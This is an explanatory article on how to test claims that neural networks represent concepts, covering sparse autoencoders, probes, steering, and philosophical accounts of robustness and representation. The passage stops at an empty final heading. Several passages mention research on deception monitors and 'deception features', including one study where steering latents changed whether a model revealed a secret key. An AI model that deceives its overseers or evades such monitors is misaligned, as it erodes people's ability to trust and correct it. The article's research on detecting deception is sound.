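# Robustness tests for claims about what a neural network represents

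## What it means to name a feature inside a model

Robustness tests check whether a concept that researchers attribute to the inside of a neural network is really there or appears only under one method of looking for it. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers in this field typically isolate an item inside a trained model, such as a neuron or a particular combination of neurons, give it a short description such as "French text", "legal terms" or "deception", and say that the model represents that concept. To test the claim, they vary the method and check whether the finding holds. They retrain or resize the tool that found the item, compare the item with an independently trained classifier, interfere with it while the model runs, or look for it in other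 languages and other models.

People hope to rely on claims about what a feature represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists fixing hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents among the hoped-for uses. A deception monitor is of little use if the feature it tracks represents something other than deception.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. In Pythia-70M, one of the small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an activation from the residual stream has 512 numbers. These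 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 axes, so the activation can be described geometrically.

Each neuron is a single axis of activation space. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect concepts to line up with the axes at all. Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to concepts. A direction $d$ is a vector of length one in activation space, and the dot product $d \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it.

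The working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis: when a concept is present, the network adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the activation. The whole activation is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each coefficient gives the strength of one concept. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The fit is looser than its fame suggests. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, note that those four words do not form an accurate parallelogram. There are also outright candidates for exceptions, such as days of the week and months, which some models arrange in a circle that needs two dimensions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the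 field, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### Superposition

A space with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a network encodes more concepts than that as directions, some of the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks trained to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the properties were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing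 in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one of them picks up about 31% of the value stored along its neighbour. Interference is less of a problem when properties are rare, because two rare properties seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of interference. It is also easier to limit in spaces with many dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

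That large language models use superposition, storing concepts along overlapping directions, is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, are weak evidence for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two concepts lie along perpendicular directions, both rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the directions don't overlap. Barez and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

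### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to learn the list from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary. Li and colleagues list its assumptions: the network computes many distinct properties of its input, each property has one direction, the directions combine by addition, and only a few are active at a time.

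An SAE is a small network that researchers train on stored activations while the language model itself stays frozen. It takes an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and turns it into a longer list $z$ with $M$ numbers, most of them zero. From $z$ it then rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

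The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each of its $M$ rows, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder has one column, which is a direction, for each entry of $z$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these columns, weighted by the values in $z$, plus a constant. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation value.

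Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the values in $z$ multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. It favours explanations with little activity. Designers usually hold each decoder column at length one, because training could otherwise shrink the values and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser.

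We can work through a case with two dimensions and three concepts by hand. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with colour, so let the concepts be red, green and blue, with directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Let the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, the biases be zero, $\sigma$ be the ReLU and $\lambda$ be 0.1.

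When only red is present, at strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into $z = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $(2, 0)$, which matches the activation exactly, and the loss is $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$.

When green is added at strength 1, the activation becomes $(1.5, 0.87)$ and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so $z = (1.5, 0, 0)$. The value for green is 0 and the value for red is too low. The reconstruction error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.90. If all three colours are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as for no colour. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart in this geometry.

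The example also exposes a flaw in the L1 penalty. With red alone, a bias of −0.05 would lower the latent's value from 2 to 1.95. That adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so training favours a value that is slightly wrong. This effect, shrinkage, is one reason why several designs now exist:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty is the early recipe, which Cunningham and colleagues used. It sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the rest.
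- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and sets all others to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active latents directly.
- BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of activations, so that one token may use more latents than another as long as the average stays at $k$.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero.
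- Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced, consist of nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must rebuild the activation from only the first latents on the list.

The researcher also chooses the dictionary size $M$. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, dictionaries range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. The main release contains more than 400 dictionaries and over 30 million latents. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of these latents probably overlap, so the total should not be used to estimate how many concepts the models hold.

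### Two meanings of "feature"

Papers in this field use "feature" both for an internal item, such as a direction or an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and for the property of the input that the item is supposed to represent. "We found a deception feature" can therefore mean that the dictionary has an entry that is active on texts about deceit, or that the model represents deceit, and the first can be true when the second is false.

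The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before people do. The third, which they loosely adopted while admitting that it is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, so under their definition, finding a feature requires a successful intervention.

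Lieberum and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by calling the learned directions latents, and Shi and colleagues follow them because it has yet to be established whether a latent matches anything in the model. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, also separates the feature from the concept and specifies concepts by descriptions in ordinary language. From here on, "latent" means the internal item, "concept" means what someone says it stands for, stated in words, and "label" means the short description that a person or a language model attaches to a latent. What it takes for a latent to *represent* its concept is a separate, contested question.

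### How a latent gets its label

Latents have no labels when training ends. To label one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, ranks the passages by the latent's value and reads those at the top. If they are all court rulings, the label might be "legal terms". *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes another method, in which the researcher intervenes on the model with the latent's decoder direction and interprets the latent by the effect.

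Nobody can read top passages for a million latents, so language models now do much of the labelling. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons. A language model receives passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. The language model then uses that description to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual values: 1 for predictions that rise and fall exactly with the latent, 0 for predictions unrelated to it. GPT-4 wrote these labels, here slightly shortened, for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries:

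| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

All five sound like plausible concepts, but the second predicts the latent's behaviour slightly worse than chance, and even the best score, 0.57, corresponds to only about a third of the variation in the latent's activity. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the latent may follow no single concept, the description may have missed the concept, or the language model may have applied a good description badly. Cunningham and colleagues mention that language models have trouble with patterns that depend on the previous or next token, and that the labelling procedure never shows the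 labeller how the latent affects the model's output.

One of their hand-checked cases shows how a good label can be incomplete. A latent in their dictionary is active mostly on apostrophes, and removing its contribution mainly lowers the probability the model assigns to a following "s", as in "let's". "Apostrophes" fairly describes what activates the latent, but other latents cover the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't", and at low values this one also responds to other punctuation. Someone who used it as an apostrophe detector would miss some apostrophes, and the top examples gave no reason to expect this.

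### Probes and steering

Two further tools recur throughout the subject, and both can begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activation values plus a constant. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

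Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, or scaling their existing component along that direction, to change the output. If steering along a direction labelled "French text" produces French, that is evidence that the direction influences the output in roughly the way the label suggests.

### Labels that fit for the wrong reason

A label can match every example the labeller looked at and still describe something other than the model, and sometimes the labeller is the source of the error. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues with BERT, an early language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found one in 80% of the sets for the model's own axes and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. For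 one axis, sentences from three different text collections suggested three confident descriptions that could not all be right. People are good at finding themes, and sentences close together in activation space tend to share one whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

The dictionary's size and sparsity penalty also affect where one latent stops and another begins. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as when a latent for "bank" divides into "investment bank" and "river bank". In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some inputs that contain the concept because a more specific latent activates instead, as when a "starts with S" latent does not activate on the word "short". In both cases, a label written from the top examples would look right.

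An SAE's dictionary also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starts can end up with substantially different dictionaries. A latent with a convincing label in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another.

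## How robustness works as evidence in science

When a latent reappears after researchers retrain the dictionary, the agreement between the two runs is some evidence, but how strong this kind of evidence is is an old question in other sciences. Philosophers discuss it under the name of robustness, a word they use in two senses. In derivational robustness, several simplified models of a system, each wrong in its own way, lead to the same result, which shows which assumptions the result depends on. The other sense is what Eronen calls multiple accessibility in *Robustness and Reality* (2015). If people can detect, measure or produce the same thing in several independent ways, they have a reason to believe that it exists.

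### The same result from several models

The biologist Richard Levins introduced derivational robustness in a 1966 essay on population biology. Animal populations are too complicated to describe in full, so every model simplifies them, and a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. Levins proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and if the models all led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem.

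Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example about predators and prey. In the simplest model, $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which prey multiply, $m$ the rate at which predators die, $a$ the rate of capture and $b$ the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles around the averages $\hat{P} = r/a$ and $\hat{V} = m/(ab)$, so the average ratio of predators to prey is

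$$\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{V}} = \frac{rb}{m}$$

A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$. The ratio of predators to prey falls, with fewer predators and more prey on average. With the invented values $r = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the averages are 10 predators and 10 prey. If the pesticide changes $r$ to 0.8 and $m$ to 0.6, they become 8 predators and 12 prey.

This model puts no limit on the growth of the prey. Weisberg adds a limit, $K$, which is the largest prey population the habitat can support. The endless cycles disappear, so they depended on the lack of a limit. The effect of the pesticide remains. With $K = 100$ and the other values as before, the pesticide changes the averages from 9 predators and 10 prey to about 7 predators and 12 prey. The effect also remains in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat. Ecologists call this effect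 the Volterra principle.

Finding the common result is the first of Weisberg's four stages. The modeller then looks for the structure that produces it in every model, interprets that structure as a description of something in the world, and varies the conditions to learn what would break the connection between the structure and the result. These stages produce a conditional statement. Other things being equal, if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and the predator death rate mostly controls the number of prey, a general pesticide will favour the prey. Only observation can establish whether a particular lake or field meets the condition.

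Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that agreement among models is not empirical confirmation. Weisberg reconstructs their argument as three cases. If the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. If she knows that they are all false, or doesn't know whether any is true, she can infer nothing about the world from their agreement. Modellers use robustness analysis precisely because all their models are false. The common result may merely reflect an assumption the models share.

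Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a model is usually partly true and partly false. It has a core $C$, which the modeller believes or wants to test, and a variable part $V_i$, which she adds for convenience. If the core implies the result $R$ in combination with each of the variable parts, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \text{ or } \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; R$$

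If the variable parts cover every possibility, $C$ alone implies $R$. If they cover only some possibilities, confidence that $C$ is responsible for $R$ should grow with the range they cover. The modeller relies on observation both to choose the core and to test its predictions.

This answers the charge that Levins wanted to replace observation, but it leaves open whether $C$ is true, which was Orzack and Sober's main worry. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* similarly argues that a result may survive the removal of one convenient assumption and still be false, because a false component common to all the models produces it. In *Robustness analysis*, a review of the debate, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) report a general consensus that agreement among models isn't by itself evidence about the world. It can raise confidence in a result when there is separate evidence for the core.

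### The same thing reached in several ways

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended Levins's idea from models to instruments, experiments and the senses. We believe in a table partly because its edges are in the same place for the eye and for the hand. In an essay of 1981, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, reprinted, Wimsatt described the procedure in four steps:

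1. Examine a variety of independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Determine how far the agreement extends and on what conditions it depends.
4. Explain any relevant failure of agreement.

The fourth step keeps a researcher from dismissing something merely because one method misses it. Wimsatt gives an example from the psychologist Donald Campbell about satellite pictures of Mars. Scientists combined many images to remove noise, so that fixed features added up and random specks averaged out. The procedure also erased Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew about the moon and could adjust the program to recover it. Otherwise, they might have taken its absence from the combined picture as evidence that no moon was there.

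In 1994 Wimsatt proposed robustness as a criterion for what is real. He defined things as robust if people have access to them in a variety of independent ways, such as detecting, measuring, deriving, defining or producing them. Under Eronen's tighter definition, a thing is robust for a scientific community at a given time insofar as that community can detect, measure, derive or produce it, or use it in explanations, in a variety of independent ways. Eronen drops "defining" because different definitions of a gene pick out different sets of things, and having several definitions doesn't make genes any more robust. By the same reasoning, three differently worded labels for a latent are no evidence that it represents anything.

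The words "insofar as" make robustness a matter of degree. Reality is hardly a matter of degree, so Eronen instead argues that the more robust a thing is, the more justified we are in believing that it is real. Robustness doesn't require any particular kind of access. Supernovae, for example, are highly robust even though nobody can produce one.

Robustness is also sufficient for some justification, but not necessary for it. A single method may be reliable enough to justify belief on its own. Something can also be real before there is robust evidence for it, as was the case with a rare type of retinal cell. In the late 1960s, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded from nerve cells in the retinas of cats and found three, out of hundreds, that responded slowly and in step with the overall level of light. They called it risky to conclude that these cells formed a distinct category, and Eronen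 thinks that belief in such a category would have been unjustified at the time. Decades later, other researchers found a rare type of retinal cell that behaves very similarly and has its own light-sensitive pigment. Researchers can now identify these cells by staining for the pigment, recording their electrical activity and disabling genes, and the cells help to explain how the body clock follows daylight.

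### Perrin's count of molecules

The classic example of robustness is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. At the start of the twentieth century, some physicists and chemists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. If atoms exist, a mole of a substance (about 18 grams for water) contains a definite number of molecules, called Avogadro's number, $N_A$. If matter is continuous, no such number exists, and there is no reason for different ways of calculating it to give the same answer.

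One of Perrin's methods was to count tiny grains of resin suspended in water. Gravity pulls the grains down and collisions with water molecules scatter them, so they thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

$$n(h) = n_0 \, e^{-N_A w h / RT}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of grains at the lowest level, $n(h)$ the number at height $h$ above it, $w$ the weight of a grain in water, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. Everything except $N_A$ can be measured. To take round, invented numbers, suppose that grains weighing $8 \times 10^{-17}$ newtons in water at 20 °C become half as numerous with every 35 micrometres of height. Then

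$$N_A = \frac{RT \ln 2}{w h} = \frac{8.31 \times 293 \times 0.693}{8 \times 10^{-17} \times 35 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{23}$$

Perrin also followed single grains as they jittered about. Albert Einstein had derived how far a grain should wander in a time $t$ if collisions with molecules cause the jitter. Along one axis, the average squared distance is

$$\langle x^2 \rangle = \frac{RT\,t}{3 \pi \eta a N_A}$$

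where $\eta$ is the viscosity of the water and $a$ the radius of the grain. This calculation needs a record of positions and times, and it makes no use of the grain's weight or of how the grains are distributed by height.

Perrin compared his results with determinations of Avogadro's number that don't involve grains. The brightness of the blue sky depends on how many molecules scatter the sunlight. Radium emits particles that turn into helium atoms, so one can count the particles and measure the gas that collects. A third calculation uses electric charge. Depositing a mole of singly charged ions takes about 96,500 coulombs, and dividing that by the charge of one electron, $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs, again gives about $6.0 \times 10^{23}$. The values available to Perrin were less exact than these modern ones, but they fell mostly between 6 and $7 \times 10^{23}$.

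His determinations were not fully independent. Both grain methods require the size of the grains and assume that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, so an error in the size or in that assumption could have spoiled both results. But the size of a resin grain does not affect the colour of the sky or the helium from radium. A sceptic would have needed to find a separate fault in each kind of measurement, and then to explain why such different faults all produced nearly the same number.

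### Independence and shared faults

Wimsatt took the arithmetic behind this reasoning from the theory of reliability. A long argument is fragile because each step can fail. If it has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time. But if three such arguments support the same conclusion and their errors are independent, all three fail only about 6% of the time.

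The same arithmetic applies to tests of a latent. Suppose that there are three tests, and that an artefact, meaning something that a method produces although nothing in the model corresponds to it, passes each of them 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that an artefact passes all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 15 of each test's 20 percentage points come from one fault that all three share, such as a flawed collection of example texts. When the fault occurs, the artefact passes every test. In the remaining 85% of cases, it passes each test separately with a probability of $0.05/0.85$, or about 5.9%, which brings each test's total back to 20%. The chance that it passes all three is now

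$$0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.059^3 \approx 0.1502$$

or about 15%, nearly nineteen times as high as before. More tests with the same fault hardly help:

| Number of tests passed | Chance for an artefact, independent tests | Chance for an artefact, shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.02% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15.001% |

A researcher wants to know how probable it is that a latent is genuine once it has passed. Suppose that half of all candidates are genuine, that a genuine one passes each test 90% of the time, independently of the other tests, and that an artefact passes a given test 20% of the time. After one pass, the probability that the candidate is genuine is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.2)$, or 82%. After three independent tests it is 99%. With the shared fault, it rises to 84% after the second test and then falls to 83% after the third. It falls because a genuine latent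 fails one test in ten, whereas an artefact that benefits from the fault never fails, so a third pass is slight evidence that the latent is an artefact. Passing one further test without the fault, with the same 20% error rate, would raise the probability from 83% to 96%.

Models can agree because they share unrealistic assumptions, as happened in biologists' debate over group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups to survive and multiply. Wimsatt recounts how Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection by different biologists, some of them sympathetic to the idea. Nearly all the models implied that group selection would seldom matter. Wade then tested it on flour beetles and found that it could outweigh individual selection acting in the opposite direction. He went back to the models and identified five unrealistic assumptions,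 each of which weakened group selection. One assumption was that a single gene governs the trait, and another was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made all of them. Wimsatt calls the models' robustness illusory, since they were less independent than they looked.

Agreement between models doesn't support a result if modellers chose the models because they produce it. For example, the Volterra principle holds in some models that use a different technique, simulating individual animals instead of whole populations. Houkes and colleagues point out that modellers may use a known result to calibrate a new technique, discarding a version that lacks the result in favour of one that has it. If they did so here, the agreement adds nothing to the case for the principle.

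Independence is hard to define exactly, but Eronen requires at least that different methods share no problematic or unconfirmed assumption. They may share well-established ones. Tests that meet this condition are unlikely to fail together. Requiring full statistical independence would be too strict, because even good methods give correlated results when they measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer and a radiation thermometer, for example, should give strongly correlated readings because both respond to the same temperature. Eronen grants that his condition may not be sufficient, and he leaves other problems open, including Jacob Stegenga's question of what to conclude when methods disagree.

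### When another method adds something

Robert Hudson (2014) doubts that using varied methods is what makes a result credible. According to Eronen, Hudson examined several famous cases and argued that each depended on scientists finding one sufficiently reliable process. Simple arithmetic gives him some support. If artefacts pass each of three independent tests 20% of the time, they pass all three 0.8% of the time. A single test that they pass 0.5% of the time is therefore better, and it is much better than three tests with a shared fault. A researcher with a limited budget may do well to improve one good test rather than add two poor ones.

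It can be hard to know that the error rate is 0.5%. Researchers can measure it by running the test on cases with known answers, if such cases exist. Otherwise, the only check on a method is another imperfect method, as Campbell argued in a passage that Wimsatt quotes. In such fields, confidence in the one reliable process rests partly on its agreement with other methods. Eronen treats Hudson's cases and Stegenga's problems as constraints that a full account of robustness must meet, not as a refutation. Since he never made robustness necessary for justified belief, he can accept that one excellent method is sometimes enough.

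Brett Calcott (2011) pointed out that independent methods that are right less than half the time don't add justification, however many of them there are. For example, three independent methods might all return "yes" to a question on which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If each method is right 60% of the time, the probability that the answer is yes rises to 77%. If each is right 50% of the time, the probability stays at 50%. If each is right 40% of the time, it falls to 23%, and every additional "yes" lowers it further.

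The limit of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. Suppose instead that there are ten, all equally likely at the outset, and that each method is right only 40% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. If three independent methods then give the same answer, there is a 96% chance that it is correct, because three independent errors would rarely coincide. This is partly why rough measurements of a number, such as Perrin's, can be convincing together. Most tests of a latent have only two outcomes, pass and fail. Passing such tests, even ten of them, is evidence that a latent is genuine only if genuine latents pass more often than artefacts do.

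Jonah Schupbach (2018) offers a more practical way to judge an additional test. As Houkes and colleagues summarise it, a new test counts when it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. The first predator-prey model left two explanations for the pesticide's effect. Either the model had captured how predators and prey interact, or the effect came from an unrealistic assumption, such as unlimited prey growth. If the assumption was responsible, removing it should have removed the effect, but the effect remained, which ruled out the rival explanation.

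Perrin's comparison fits the account well. Someone who blamed the first results on a peculiarity of resin grains had no reason to expect measurements of the sky's light to give the same value for Avogadro's number. A third kind of grain would have been a weaker test, since the same peculiarity might have affected it too.

A researcher can also use this account to choose the next test. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" is active on a hundred passages in which somebody lies, and the word "lie" appears in every one. The latent may represent deception, or it may respond to the word. Another thousand passages of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. The researcher could distinguish them with passages where someone deceives without the word appearing and passages where people lie down to sleep. This approach can only rule out alternative explanations that somebody has thought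 of. The assumptions behind the group-selection models survived for years because nobody had considered that they might explain the agreement.

### What retraining a dictionary varies

Retraining an SAE's dictionary with a different seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights, is closer to derivational robustness than to multiple accessibility. In Levins's terms, the seed is the variable part, and the core is everything the researcher keeps the same: the stored activations, the size and design of the dictionary, the loss, and the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. If a latent appears with every seed, it doesn't depend on the starting weights. But agreement between runs can't reveal a fault in the core, because every run would share it.

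Some models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a dictionary can describe only with single directions. Several runs might divide the circle into the same few latents, each with a tidy label such as "Monday", even if the model treats the circle as one thing. The latents would be stable across runs, but it would be wrong to claim that the model stores each day along its own direction.

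The comparison with Levins's models slightly understates the evidence that dictionaries provide. His models are equations, which one can compare without observing any animals, whereas researchers fit a dictionary to measurements of a real network. A latent that survives retraining therefore reflects some regularity in those measurements, so Orzack and Sober's complaint about missing observation doesn't fully apply. But every run uses the same measurements, so retraining is more like analysing one experiment's data several times than like Perrin's use of evidence from both grains of resin and the sky.

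Multiple accessibility would require methods that don't rely on all of the core assumptions. A probe, for example, doesn't assume that only a few directions are active at once. An intervention measures how the model's output changes, which retraining the dictionary can't show. But both methods may still share a doubtful assumption with the dictionary, because in their usual forms they treat the concept as a single direction.

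## Stating the claim before testing it

"The model represents deception" can mean at least four things, and a test that supports one may not be evidence for another. The weakest claim is that a probe can predict from the activations whether deception is present. A stronger claim is that deception has its own direction or latent. A third is that the model's later computation uses that direction or latent as information about deception. The strongest is that deception is one of the categories into which the model itself divides its inputs, rather than one that researchers have imposed.

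| Claim about a concept X | What would refute it | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode X from the activations | No suitable probe beats chance on new examples | Probes on unseen examples, including ones that merely resemble X |
| X has its own direction or latent | The latent stays silent on many cases of X, or is active on things that merely resemble X | Near-miss examples, comparison with a probe, retraining and resizing the dictionary, other languages |
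| The model uses the direction as information about X | Changing the direction has no effect where X matters, or an effect unrelated to X | Interventions while the model runs |
| X is one of the model's own units | Equally good dictionaries divide the inputs differently, and nothing in the model's computation favours X | Other seeds, sizes and architectures, interventions, other models |

A probe can sometimes decode a concept that has no direction of its own. Suppose a model records along one direction whether a statement answers "yes" to a question, and along another whether the right answer is "yes". The statement is false when the two differ. A flexible probe could compare them and detect false statements even if the model never makes that comparison. A direction can also track a concept without controlling it, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports for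 deception.

The strongest claim may not be definitely true or false. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that every network has a single true decomposition. Biologists can describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and the best description depends on what they want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that choosing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already commits a researcher to a theory of what features are like, so the dictionary it learns can't settle the question alone.

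### What gives a latent its content

Philosophers use "vehicle" for an internal item that represents something, such as a latent, and "content" for what it represents. The concept in a latent's label is therefore its proposed content. The LessWrong post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* introduced these terms to interpretability researchers.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a proposed content the right one. It may depend on which inputs activate the vehicle, how the vehicle affects the output, or how it relates to other vehicles. Some theories appeal to shared structure, as when distances between dots on a map mirror distances between towns. The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines several of these elements. On his account, internal items have relations to the world that a system can exploit, and they interact in internal processes. Both the relations and the processes serve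 some task the system performs.

Researchers who label latents implicitly choose among these answers. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) calls 112 latents "deception features" because steering them changed whether a model revealed a secret key. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks out the latents whose average activity differs most between instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. Keeping a key secret, following an instruction to deceive, and reading about a liar are different things, and a latent could track any one of them without tracking the others.

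### Harding's conditions for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes experimental tests for three conditions on representation that many philosophers accept. The conditions are that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the model uses that information to perform its task, and that the activations could misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

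A probe can show that the activations carry information. Let $Z$ be the property, such as whether a passage is deceptive, and $h$ the activation. If $L$ is the probe's expected loss on new examples, a measure that penalises confident wrong predictions, then

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\ge\; H(Z) - L$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $I(Z;h)$ is the information gained. If half the passages are deceptive, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about whether a passage is deceptive. A high loss shows little about how much information the activations carry, because a better probe might have a lower loss.

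To test for use, a researcher removes the information about the property from the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using the information. If the model switches to 99% "was" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed something else.

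Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention should make the outputs of every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. An experiment can check only some of these probes, so the evidence for use comes in degrees.

The third condition separates representing something from merely carrying information about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains that a representation can be false, whereas smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She can change the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If her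 explanation is right, BERT should then assign the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but omits misrepresentation, because it argues that neither representing nor misrepresenting something is enough by itself to explain success or failure. Even if that is right, looking for misrepresentation is a useful test. If a "deception" latent is active when an honest character speaks, and the model then continues the story as though the character had lied, the label explains the model's error as well as its successes.

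### Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief

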